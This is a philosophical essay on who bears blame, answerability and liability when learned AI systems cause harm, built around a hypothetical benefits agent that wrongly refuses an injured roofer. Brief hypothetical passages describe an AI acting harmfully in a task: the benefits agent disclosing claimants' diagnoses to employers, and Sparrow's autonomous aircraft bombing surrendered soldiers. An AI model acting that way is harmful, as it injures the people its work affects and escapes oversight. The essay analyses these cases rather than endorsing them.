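# Accountability for outcomes when AI decision-makers are learned systems

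## What does accountability require, and what makes a learned system different?

Accountability for automated decisions, a subject in moral philosophy, law and public administration, concerns who must explain, who deserves blame and who must pay when a computer system's decision harms someone. Philosophers were asking this about ordinary computer programs in the 1980s. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data or to a reward rather than from rules that somebody wrote, have made the question harder. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the less control people have over what such machines do, the less reasonable it is to hold those people responsible. He called the result a "responsibility gap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), which reports his argument, adds that many of the people behind a technological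 failure could have acted differently, even where it is hard to identify which one should answer for it.

This dispute is partly about machines and partly about the word "responsible", which people use to mean several different things. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish those meanings.

### The benefits office

A public agency that pays disability benefit has bought a trained agent from a private supplier. This software reads the claim form and the medical reports, writes to claimants for missing papers, and then grants or refuses the claim. A second learned model gives every decision a doubt score and passes the most doubtful ones to a caseworker, who can confirm or overturn them. The rest go out unread. The head of the agency signed the contract and decided how many files the caseworker sees. A claimant who is refused can appeal to a tribunal, which can reverse the decision.

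One of the claimants is a roofer with a damaged spine who meets the legal test for the benefit. The agent refuses him, the second model gives the refusal a low doubt score, and the letter goes out although nobody at the agency has looked at it.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks what was responsible for the refusal may only want to know what caused it. The causes include the agent's output, the low doubt score, the supplier's choice of past cases to train on, and the head's signature. Identifying them does not settle who is to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that she had no reason to expect. She caused it but may well be innocent. Philosophers usually use "responsibility" to mean moral responsibility, which is being an appropriate target of praise or blame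 for an act or its results.

Answerability means owing others an explanation of one's reasons, and a person can be answerable without having done anything wrong. The head of the agency owes the roofer an account of the refusal even if she chose the system with great care, and that account may clear her of blame. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or to bear a penalty for it. Legislatures can make liability depend on fault, or they can require the agency to compensate the roofer for the lost months however careful everyone was.

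People also say "the caseworker is responsible for doubtful files" to mean only that the work is hers. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of how different disciplines use these terms, separates this forward-looking responsibility for a task from the backward-looking kind that people argue about after a failure. The roofer's file never reached the caseworker, so she was not responsible for it in the forward-looking sense either.

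### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Gary Watson, whose 1996 argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. Conduct is attributable to a person when it comes from what she values and so reveals something about her. Accountability, in Watson's usage, involves other people, who demand certain conduct of her and respond adversely when she falls short. Adverse treatment raises a question of fairness that attributability does not. For example, a cruel act by a man who grew up in squalor may be fully attributable to him, but it may still be right to blame him less if his circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for the standard he broke.

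Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that there are three kinds of responsibility, and his later book *Responsibility From the Margins* assigns each its own set of required capacities. On his view, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgement of reasons, and accountability her regard for others. Suppose a human official had refused the roofer. One might complain that she is callous, that she weighed the surgeon's letter badly, or that she did not care what happened to him. These are separate complaints, since a kind and attentive official can still weigh a letter badly. Shoemaker was thinking of hard human cases such as dementia, depression and psychopathy, in which people seem responsible in some ways and not in others.

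Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, denies that there is more than one kind of moral responsibility. She holds that to call someone morally responsible for something is to treat that person as open in principle to a demand for justification, which is why people are not responsible for their height or heartbeat. What Shoemaker calls accountability is, for Smith, answerability in cases where a person has broken an obligation to others. They disagree about a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, even though he is a serial killer and she judges him to be worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love is part of who she is and that she cannot be asked to give reasons for it. Smith suspects that it does rest on reasons, found in the history mother and son share, but admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement rationally.

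This disagreement still matters for machines. If Smith is right, anything that cannot answer for its judgements is not morally responsible in any sense. Shoemaker's scheme leaves open whether a system could have something like a character but no reasons to give.

### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). A person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have been aware of the relevant facts or at least able to become aware of them. In the entry's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and seems to have an excuse. Philosophers have proposed that,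 to be blameworthy, he must be aware of the act, its moral significance and its likely consequences, and some add that he must believe he had an alternative.

The caseworker in the benefits office does not meet the control condition, because nothing she did or failed to do could have changed the roofer's letter. The head controlled the purchase and how many files a human reads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of outcomes, cites Carolina Sartorio's principle that a person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided that she meets the knowledge condition. Whether the head's responsibility for the purchase extends to the refusal therefore depends largely on what the head could foresee.

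Philosophers disagree about how exact foresight must be for someone to be blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas require a belief that an event of just the kind that occurred might follow. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini accept a more general belief, so on their view John would be blameworthy if he thought that somebody might get hurt. Suppose the head knew from the supplier's tests that 3 in 100 valid claims would fail, but not that many of these would come from manual workers with old injuries. She could be blamed for the refusal of the roofer's claim under the general standard, but may well not be under the exact one. This otherwise rather academic difference can determine whether someone is to blame when we know how often a system will err but not where.

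Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If John threw away the operating booklet unread, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for not knowing what the button did. An agency head who never opened the test report is in much the same position. Zimmerman and others agree that blame can be traced back to an earlier act in this way, but they apply the same test to that act. John is to blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing, and the same question then arises for that ignorance. This argument excuses a great deal of ordinary carelessness. Critics object that such strict demands for conscious awareness excuse too many people who seem plainly blameworthy, such as a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy.

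### Accountability as a relation

Accountability, as scholars of public administration use the word, requires a second party, whereas a person can deserve blame even if nobody is in a position to question her. These scholars define accountability in many ways. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. In 2007, Mark Bovens proposed a narrow definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that later work still draws on. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

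The roofer's appeal follows Bovens's stages. First, the agency (the actor) must inform the tribunal (the forum) by handing over the decision, the evidence and its reasons. Next, in the debate stage, the tribunal can ask why the agency gave the surgeon's letter so little weight, and can reject an evasive answer. Finally, the tribunal judges, and consequences may follow: the tribunal reverses the refusal, the agency pays arrears, and perhaps a minister summons the agency's head.

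The definition says "may" because, for Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes giving an account from merely supplying information. He avoided the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress, and because forums also approve and reward. The consequences can come from a different body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Other writers require less. Fox, as Cranefield and Oren recount, calls accountability soft when an institution can only demand answers, and hard when it can also sanction or compensate.

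Cranefield and Oren adopt an existing list of four remedies: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. Only punishment requires a finding that somebody behaved badly. The roofer can receive his benefit and arrears, and the agency can change its procedures, even while blame is disputed.

Bovens also distinguished accountability from several things that are mistaken for it. If the agency publishes the agent's error rates, that is transparency. It supplies material that a forum could use, but no forum has yet asked a question. Consulting disability groups before the purchase is participation, which comes before the decision, whereas accountability comes after it. Control is broader than accountability and also includes orders, budgets and financial incentives. The difference between control and accountability matters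 for learned systems because the supplier can retrain the agent after a run of reversals, possibly improving its behaviour, without anyone having to explain or justify anything.

An agency usually faces several forums at once, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. The benefits office answers to the tribunal as a legal forum, the national audit office as an administrative one, and parliament as a political one. Professional bodies and charities for disabled people may also want answers. These forums apply different criteria, so an auditor may praise the cost per claim while the tribunal finds the refusals unlawful.

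### A written rule and a trained model

Before the agency bought the agent, it decided some claims by a written rule that refused a claim if income exceeded X. Someone wrote that rule on a particular date, under a particular statute. The claimant could read it, work out by hand the result for any income, and ask why the limit wasn't a little higher. If the outcome was wrong, either the rule was bad, an official had misapplied it, or the income figure was false.

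The trained agent contains no such sentence. It computes its output from the claim using *parameters*, numbers that weight the inputs and intermediate results. A small model has a dozen of them and a large one has many billions. Nobody picks their values one by one, and a single parameter in a large model seldom corresponds to anything an official would recognise as a ground for refusal.

People do choose the *objective*, the quantity that training should increase. The supplier might choose the average score per decision. The *reward* is the score a particular decision earns, for example +1 if the decision still stands after a year and −1 if the tribunal reverses it. It records the result but not the reasons.

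An *update* is the small change that training makes to the parameters once the score is in. In one simple method each parameter moves so as to make well-scored decisions more likely and badly scored ones less likely:

new value = old value + step size × reward × sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the rate at which the logarithm of the probability of the chosen decision changes with the parameter. For example, a simple agent might use the standard logistic formula to convert a weighted sum of facts into a probability of granting. Its weight on severity of injury is 0.30, the roofer's severity rating is 5, and the probability of a grant is 0.4. The agent refuses, and the tribunal later reverses the refusal, so the reward is −1. The sensitivity of a refusal to this weight is −0.4 × 5 = −2. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.01 × (−1) × (−2) = 0.02, to 0.32. After a few hundred thousand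 such corrections, the agent may treat severe injuries quite differently, although no one wrote an instruction to do so.

An investigator can still inspect the objective, the reward formula, the training cases, the code, the test results and, if the supplier hands them over, the parameters. She can also rerun the roofer's claim with one fact changed and see whether the output changes. Nothing she inspects will include a statement of the ground on which his claim failed. The agent may well give reasons in its letter, but those are another output of the same parameters, and she would have to establish separately whether they match what produced the refusal.

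This kind of opacity is different from secrecy, though the two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes the risk scores that judges in several American states used for parole and sentencing. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed the scores of 7,000 defendants and reported that they predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. Whether or not that finding was correct, the judges did not fully understand how the scores were produced, in part because the formula was proprietary. A court order can require a company to disclose a secret formula. Disclosure would help the roofer much less, because his lawyers could have every parameter and still not know why he lost.

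Rules and learned systems differ more consistently in authorship than in how easily people can understand them. Disability law contains many phrases, such as "unable to work", that no official applies mechanically, and nobody can find the reason for a refusal by inspecting the official's neurons. Some conventional programs have grown so large that no single person understands them, while a fitted formula with five weights is almost as legible as a rule. But whoever wrote the income limit had, or should have had, a reason for its content, whereas the value 0.32 came only from a procedure. The people who can be asked about that value are those who chose the procedure, the data and the reward. They controlled all three, but they could mostly foresee only a rate of error and hardly ever a particular refusal.

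### Where results can serve as the standard

Results can be used to train the benefits office's system, judge its staff and assign liability, and one can favour using them for one of these purposes while opposing it for another. In training, results determine the reward. An outcome-optimising procedure is a method that adjusts a system, or the people running it, to raise a score computed from results. The supplier's update rule is one such procedure.

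The head can judge the caseworker by how many of the caseworker's decisions survive appeal, which is outcome accountability, or by whether the caseworker read the file, asked for missing evidence and gave relevant reasons, which is process accountability. Bovens mentions a similar division in the older literature, between accountability for the product and for the procedure. His account of accountability's purposes suggests that neither standard suits every purpose. He asks whether an arrangement keeps public bodies focused on desirable outcomes for society when the purpose is learning, and whether it curbs abuse when the purpose is to prevent abuse of power. An agency that refuses people without considering their evidence abuses its power even if most of the refusals turn out to be correct.

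The same choice arises in liability. A court that requires fault will examine how the supplier and the agency tested the agent, what warnings they had, and how they dealt with complaints. Under liability without fault, the court needs to establish only the harm and its cause. This would help the roofer considerably, because he would not have to show that anyone was careless in building or buying the agent. The agency would pay even where more care would not have prevented the harm.

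An agency short of money might well use one figure, the rate of reversals on appeal, to train the agent, rank the caseworkers and trigger the compensation payments. A wrongly refused claimant who is too ill or discouraged to appeal would then count as a success for all three purposes.

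## Does machine learning leave harms for which nobody is responsible?

Even if the supplier tested its agent well and the head of the agency read the results carefully, the roofer has still lost his benefit, and he may reasonably feel that somebody wronged him. Matthias claimed that in some cases like this one, there is nobody the victim could fairly blame. A responsibility gap, in this strict sense, is a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for being blamed.

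Saying that nobody is responsible for a harm is a stronger claim than saying that the culprit is hard to find. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter that denies that responsibility gaps necessarily arise, illustrates the difference with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was poorly designed. It is very hard to say how much responsibility each person bears, but several people certainly bear some. Writers do not always use "responsibility gap" in the strict sense that nobody is responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes to replace it with two, one for problems of knowledge and one for problems of control.

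### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. An operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for how she uses it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks that learning machines upset this arrangement, and one can set out his reasoning in four steps:

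1. It is fair to blame a person for what a machine does only if she meets the control and knowledge conditions.
2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its maker cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. The operator is no better placed. She cannot predict the machine either, and often she cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
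4. For a growing class of harms, therefore, it is unfair to blame either the maker or the operator.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. The system learns by trial and error, so its maker has to allow it to make errors. Matthias contrasts this with a program written line by line, where he says every error is the programmer's. He does not expect society to give up learning machines, since simpler programs could not do their work, so he calls for changes in moral practice and in law.

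The second step applies best to a machine that keeps learning after delivery. The benefits agent's parameters stay fixed between the supplier's updates, so the supplier can run thousands of old claims through each version before releasing it. The supplier cannot test every possible claim, but it can learn a lot about how that version behaves.

Two of Matthias's own cases also do not fit his diagnosis well. In one, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Since this vehicle does not learn, harms for which nobody is responsible must have existed before learning systems, which can only have added to them. The other case is a program that diagnoses lung cancer, whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely, which meant more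 false alarms. The designers foresaw and chose this kind of error, so if they are blameless when a healthy patient is diagnosed with cancer, it is because they chose well and not because they could not have known.

### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion by ruling out candidates for responsibility. He holds that nobody can fight a just war unless someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons, though none that could justify the attack. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the war crime.

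The programmers have a defence if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, because the buyer then accepted the risk. Sparrow gives more weight to a second defence. If the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

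Sparrow accepts that commanding officers are responsible for what existing weapons do, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery to fire is responsible for the shells that land off target. He thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. He also rules out holding the machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Either nobody is responsible for the deaths, or the army punishes an officer for something she did not control. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible themselves.

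Sparrow's argument depends on the machine being autonomous in the sense that its actions come from its own ends. He concedes that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. The benefits agent decides claims using weights shaped by the supplier's reward, so it looks much more like the artillery.

Other critics have defended the second candidate. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Johannes Himmelreich rejects, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the assumption that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm. The head of the benefits office is in a similar position. She cannot choose which claimants the agent refuses, but she decides whether anyone reads the refusals before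 they go out, and she could switch the agent off. If that is enough control to make her responsible, Sparrow's gap covers only the harms that nobody in authority could have prevented by giving a different order.

### Foreseeing the kind but not the instance

The main reply to Matthias is that the supplier and the head both knew that some people with valid claims would be wrongly refused, even though nobody could have named the roofer in advance. If the agency receives 10,000 valid claims a year and the agent wrongly refuses 3 in 100 of them, as it did in the supplier's tests, the supplier should expect 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 wrongful refusals. If the errors are independent of each other, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, so the number will fall between roughly 265 and 335 in 19 years out of 20. The chance of a year with no wrongful refusals is 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is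 practically zero. Even among 100 valid claims, the chance of no wrongful refusals is only about 5%.

Matthias dismissed this reply in a footnote. He wrote that perhaps 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, but that this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help with the question of responsibility. But blame does not seem to require a guarantee. A driver who jumps the same red light every night cannot say when he will hit someone, or whom, and nobody would excuse him for that reason. In another footnote Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning of their dangers, though he regards this as a separate point. That point is nearly all of the roofer's complaint, which is that one organisation sold, and another switched on, a system that both knew would refuse some people who were entitled to the money.

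However, foreseeing a harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. Suppose that the officials who used to decide these claims wrongly refused 5% of the valid ones, and that no affordable check could have brought the agent's rate below 3%. The head then foresaw 300 wrongful refusals, but she also prevented about 200, and it would be odd to blame her. But if hiring one more caseworker could have halved the agent's errors, blaming her would seem fair. She knew the same facts about the agent in both cases, so whether she is to blame depends on whether the risk was justified.

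Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller develop this line of thought, as reported in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021). Simpson and Müller argue that society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Makers of learning systems must likewise reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and keep failures as rare as is technically feasible. If they do, some harms will remain for which nobody is culpable, but this will not be a moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to begging the question, because we know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while lawyers are still arguing about what it means for artificial intelligence. The objection is fair, but settling the standard of care is a task for regulators and courts, and the lack of a settled standard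 does not show that blame is impossible.

The reply from foresight gets weaker the less a harm resembles those that somebody measured. An average wrongful refusal rate of 3% can hide a much higher rate for one group. If 1,000 of the 10,000 valid claims come from manual workers, the agent could wrongly refuse 12% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's, and the total would still be 120 + 180 = 300. A supplier that had calculated only the average would not know about the higher rate for manual workers. It could easily have checked, so its ignorance is probably culpable.

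Some failures, though, are of a kind that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the agent, when requesting missing papers, starts writing to claimants' employers and mentions the claimants' diagnoses. If foreseeing that "something might go wrong" were enough to make the supplier responsible, inventors would be responsible for any harm their inventions caused, since everybody foresees that much about every technology. Philosophers already disagree about how specific foresight must be in simple cases such as John and the treadmill. Matthias's argument still applies to new kinds of harm caused by a system that people had tested with proper care, but this is a much smaller class than the one he described.

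### Does a remaining gap matter?

Several philosophers have asked whether we should worry about responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which nobody is responsible. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides these philosophers into sceptics who deny that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned.

Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but thinks they need not trouble us too much. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, quotes his main claims to dispute them. According to Königs, anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led a machine to cause harm is clearly blameworthy, however autonomous the machine was. Gaps can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. This partly answers the common worry that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible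 for it, since careless people would still face blame.

Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is undesirable by definition, just as a calamity is. This proves little, because a definition doesn't establish how bad the gap is, and Champagne himself says that it is at minimum a problem in the way the mind-body problem is. His more substantial objection is that engineers cannot foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot does. If such a robot spontaneously murdered people, he writes, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. But he means autonomy in a strict sense, close to free will, and he grants that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. It matters very much who built the benefits agent, because a supplier that rewards it for saving money will get more refusals than one that rewards it for decisions that survive appeal.

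Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* goes further than Königs and denies that technology creates a gap at all. Tigard draws on Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to suggest that we can hold an artificial system to account by sanctioning it and correcting its behaviour. Correcting the system may help future claimants, but it gives the roofer no explanation and no one to question. Tigard removes the gap largely by broadening what counts as holding someone responsible, and he leaves Matthias's narrower claim about blaming makers and operators mostly unanswered.

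In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and that making them possible is an advantage of autonomous machines. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral considerations conflict and every option leaves something to regret. Suppose the agency had 800 places in a care scheme and 1,000 people with an equally good claim to one. An official who had to turn away 200 of them might regret that for years, and handing the choice to a machine could spare her. This is a serious reason to accept a gap, but it does not apply to the roofer, who met the legal test. The choice between paying him and refusing him was not tragic. An agency could also misuse the argument by describing its own budget cuts as tragic choices.

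### Taking responsibility voluntarily

Someone could also fill the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. Maximilian Kiener holds, as Champagne notes, that a person can also accept it after the harm has happened. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for the systems they design, because they are morally entangled with them.

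These proposals soften Sparrow's dilemma, since it is less unfair to impose consequences on an officer who agreed to them beforehand. The head of the benefits office might announce that she will answer personally for every refusal. The roofer would then know whom to ask, and he could expect an apology and his arrears. She can take on answerability and the duty to compensate this way, but whether she is blameworthy still depends on what she did and knew. So a gap in blame would remain, although it would matter less to the roofer. The arrangement also works only if somebody volunteers and the consequences are serious enough that accepting them is more than a gesture.

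Kiener has since argued in *AI and Responsibility* that people who cause a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it even if they were not at fault. Kiener concludes that artificial intelligence leaves us with too many responsible people rather than none.

### Four gaps instead of one

Most of this dispute is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the absence of anyone to blame a culpability gap, and they think attention to it has obscured three other gaps. At the benefits office, there is a culpability gap if the supplier, the head and the caseworker all have good excuses for the roofer being refused benefits.

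A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their conduct to each other. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because a learned system produced it. A caseworker who confirms one of the agent's doubtful refusals may likewise be unable to tell the claimant the reasons for it.

Public accountability, in Bovens's sense, suffers when discretion passes from officials who met claimants to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public cannot easily examine. If a parliamentary committee asks the head why back injuries count for so little, she may have to refer the committee to the supplier, which may cite commercial confidentiality.

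The active responsibility gap concerns duties before any harm occurs. People who design or use a system may not realise they have a duty to prevent harm, or they may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. An engineer at the supplier might believe that her job is to raise the agent's score, and never think about the claimants who were too ill to appeal.

This classification shows that the argument about foresight can settle little. With better testing, everyone might know exactly how often the agent errs, and the head might accept full blame for those errors, but the committee would still not know why back injuries count for so little. Unlike the other gaps, the fourth, the active responsibility gap, can give the roofer someone to blame, because an engineer who neglects an obvious duty may well deserve blame for it.

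Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning is the only source of these gaps. Bureaucracies and companies caused harms without a clear culprit long before they used learned systems. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

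### When the rule was there to read

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, failed in much the same way, even though anyone could follow its rule. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. For example, a woman might earn 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June. The formula would assign her 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported none, and so produce a debt she did not owe.

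Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the method did not fit existing law. The Australian government nevertheless used it against hundreds of thousands of people and largely left them to prove that they owed nothing. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

Robodebt was not a responsibility gap in the strict sense, because officials and ministers knew, or should have known, what the formula did. It therefore does not refute Matthias, who argued that learning is sufficient for a gap, not that it is necessary. But it does count against his view that every error in ordinary software is the programmer's, because the debts would have been false even if the programmers had carried out their instructions perfectly. It also shows that accountability can fail for years even when people have both control and foresight. So when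 nobody answers for harm done by a learned system, we cannot assume that learning is the reason. Outsourcing, official indifference and a burden of proof that falls on the claimant may explain it just as well.

Automation does not always leave harms for which nobody is responsible. Lifts had human operators until about a century ago. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* notes that when the operators disappeared, their responsibility for accidents moved to the manufacturer if the design was faulty, to the building's owner if the maintenance was poor, and to the passenger if she had misused the lift. Matthias could answer that those lifts did not learn, but the supplier and the agency can also be guilty of faulty design and poor maintenance, and the same division would cover much of what goes wrong at the benefits office.

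Learning does make it harder to prove that a system is at fault. Once somebody obtained the Robodebt formula, a single worked example was enough to show what was wrong with it. The roofer's lawyers have no such formula, so to show that the agent treats manual workers badly, they would need thousands of decisions, which only the agency and the supplier hold, and they would need to know which ones were wrong. If neither organisation ever compared the error rates, their staff could truthfully say that they did not know, and they have an incentive not to find out unless somebody requires them to.

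## Can something whose behaviour was determined by training be a responsible agent?

The roofer could also blame the agent itself. Sparrow ruled machines out as responsible agents because they cannot suffer punishment, but many people rule them out for the simpler reason that the agent could only do what its training made it do. This reason is weaker than it seems, because something similar may be true of the official who used to decide these claims. Her genes, schooling and twenty years in the job made her the official she was, and she chose very little of that. Philosophers discussed this difficulty, as the problem of free will, long before learning machines existed.

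Determinism is the thesis that what has already happened necessitates everything that happens next. Compatibilists think that people could be free and responsible even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians, believe that determinism is false and that we are sometimes free. Others think that nobody is responsible, whether or not determinism is true (The Information Philosopher, *Free Will*). *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists. If compatibilists are right, the supplier's ability to rerun the roofer's claim and get the same refusal every time does not by itself show that the agent is not responsible.

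### Ultimate responsibility and resentment

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her values and preferences. To be ultimately responsible for the act, she must therefore be ultimately responsible for being that way, at least in some respects. This requires her to have consciously chosen her values, not just caused herself to have them. But she could choose them only by applying principles she already had, and she would need to have chosen those too, by applying still earlier ones. Nobody can complete such a series, so ultimate responsibility is impossible.

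If the official decides at forty to be more generous to claimants, and succeeds, then on Galen Strawson's view both her wish to change and her success depend on how heredity and earlier experience had left her. Likewise, if the supplier let the benefits agent pick the cases for its next round of training, its choices would depend on its present parameters, which earlier training produced.

Strawson denies a very strong kind of responsibility, which he describes as the kind that would make it at least intelligible to say that someone justly suffers eternal torment in hell. In a later essay, *The Bounds of Freedom*, he accepts that people can be fully responsible for what they do in a compatibilist sense, and a tribunal hardly needs more than that. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, also criticizes the demand for self-creation.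 He points out that some of our everyday ideas about responsibility support it and others contradict it, which makes it a weak basis for such a sweeping conclusion.

In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, started instead from what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which respond to the good or ill will that people show each other. According to the Open University's *New light on compatibilist versus incompatibilist debate*, he thought these attitudes were so basic to human life that it is useless to question them as a whole.

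We give up resentment in particular cases for two sorts of reason. Sometimes the person has an excuse, such as not knowing what she was doing. In other cases we cannot make the usual demands of her, as with a small child, and we then take an "objective attitude", treating her as someone to manage or cure. P. F. Strawson wrote of such a person that "you may fight with him, you cannot quarrel with him" (quoted by the Open University). Determinism supplies neither reason, because it does not imply that everyone acts in ignorance or that everyone is like a small child.

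According to Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, P. F. Strawson's central claim is that no general thesis could give us reason to abandon attitudes such as resentment. Some readers take him to mean that we are psychologically unable to give them up. That would be a poor defence, since being unable to stop resenting people doesn't make resentment fair. Others take him to mean that we cannot use ideas such as fairness and desert to condemn the whole practice that gives those ideas their meaning. This is a better argument, although Galen Strawson can still reply that punishment may feel fitting, and be practically indispensable, without being ultimately just.

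For P. F. Strawson, the official's causal history gives the roofer no reason to stop resenting her. He may have reason not to resent the AI agent, but only because it shows him neither good will nor ill will. Its supplier and its owner already take what Strawson calls the objective attitude to it. They test and adjust it, and will eventually replace it.

### Responding to reasons and owning the mechanism

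Compatibilists still have to say which determined agents are responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave an influential answer in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They require that the mechanism behind an act respond to reasons and be the agent's own.

We apply the first requirement by holding fixed the mechanism that produced the act and asking how it would operate if the reasons were different. The mechanism must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral reasons, and be able to produce a different act in response to at least some of them. If a shoplifter would have taken nothing had he noticed a guard, he passes at least the second part of this test. A man whose arm knocks over a display during a seizure fails it, because no reason would have kept his arm still. Determinism does not affect the result, since the test concerns what would happen in other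 circumstances.

The benefits agent partly passes. Suppose the correction described earlier changed only the weight on severity, from 0.30 to 0.32. The roofer's chance of a grant is then about 42%. If his injury had been rated 8 instead of 5, the log-odds would have been 0.32 × 3 = 0.96 higher and his chance about 66%. Severity is a legal reason for paying him, and the agent's output varies with it. But the output may also vary with the layout of a hospital's forms, if that hospital's patients seldom appeal, and layout is not a reason to grant or refuse a claim. If a court ruled that chronic pain must count, an official could apply the ruling the next morning. This agent would have to be retrained first, although one built on a language model might adapt as soon as someone added the ruling to its instructions.

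Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models respond to reasons. A language model turns text into a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Keshet argues that statistical correlations govern this process and that the model does not recognise reasons as reasons. On this view, the model's words have meaning for the people who read them, as a thermometer's reading does, but not for the model itself.

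The appeal to statistics is not enough, because Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns how behaviour varies with reasons, whether statistics or neurons produce it. Systems trained on reward also commonly produce sample outputs during training and receive a score for each, contrary to Keshet's assumptions that models learn only by predicting text and that sampling plays no part in training. Whether a model recognises a reason as a reason is harder to settle. A test can show that severity changes the decision, but it cannot easily show that the agent treats severity as a reason to favour the claimant.

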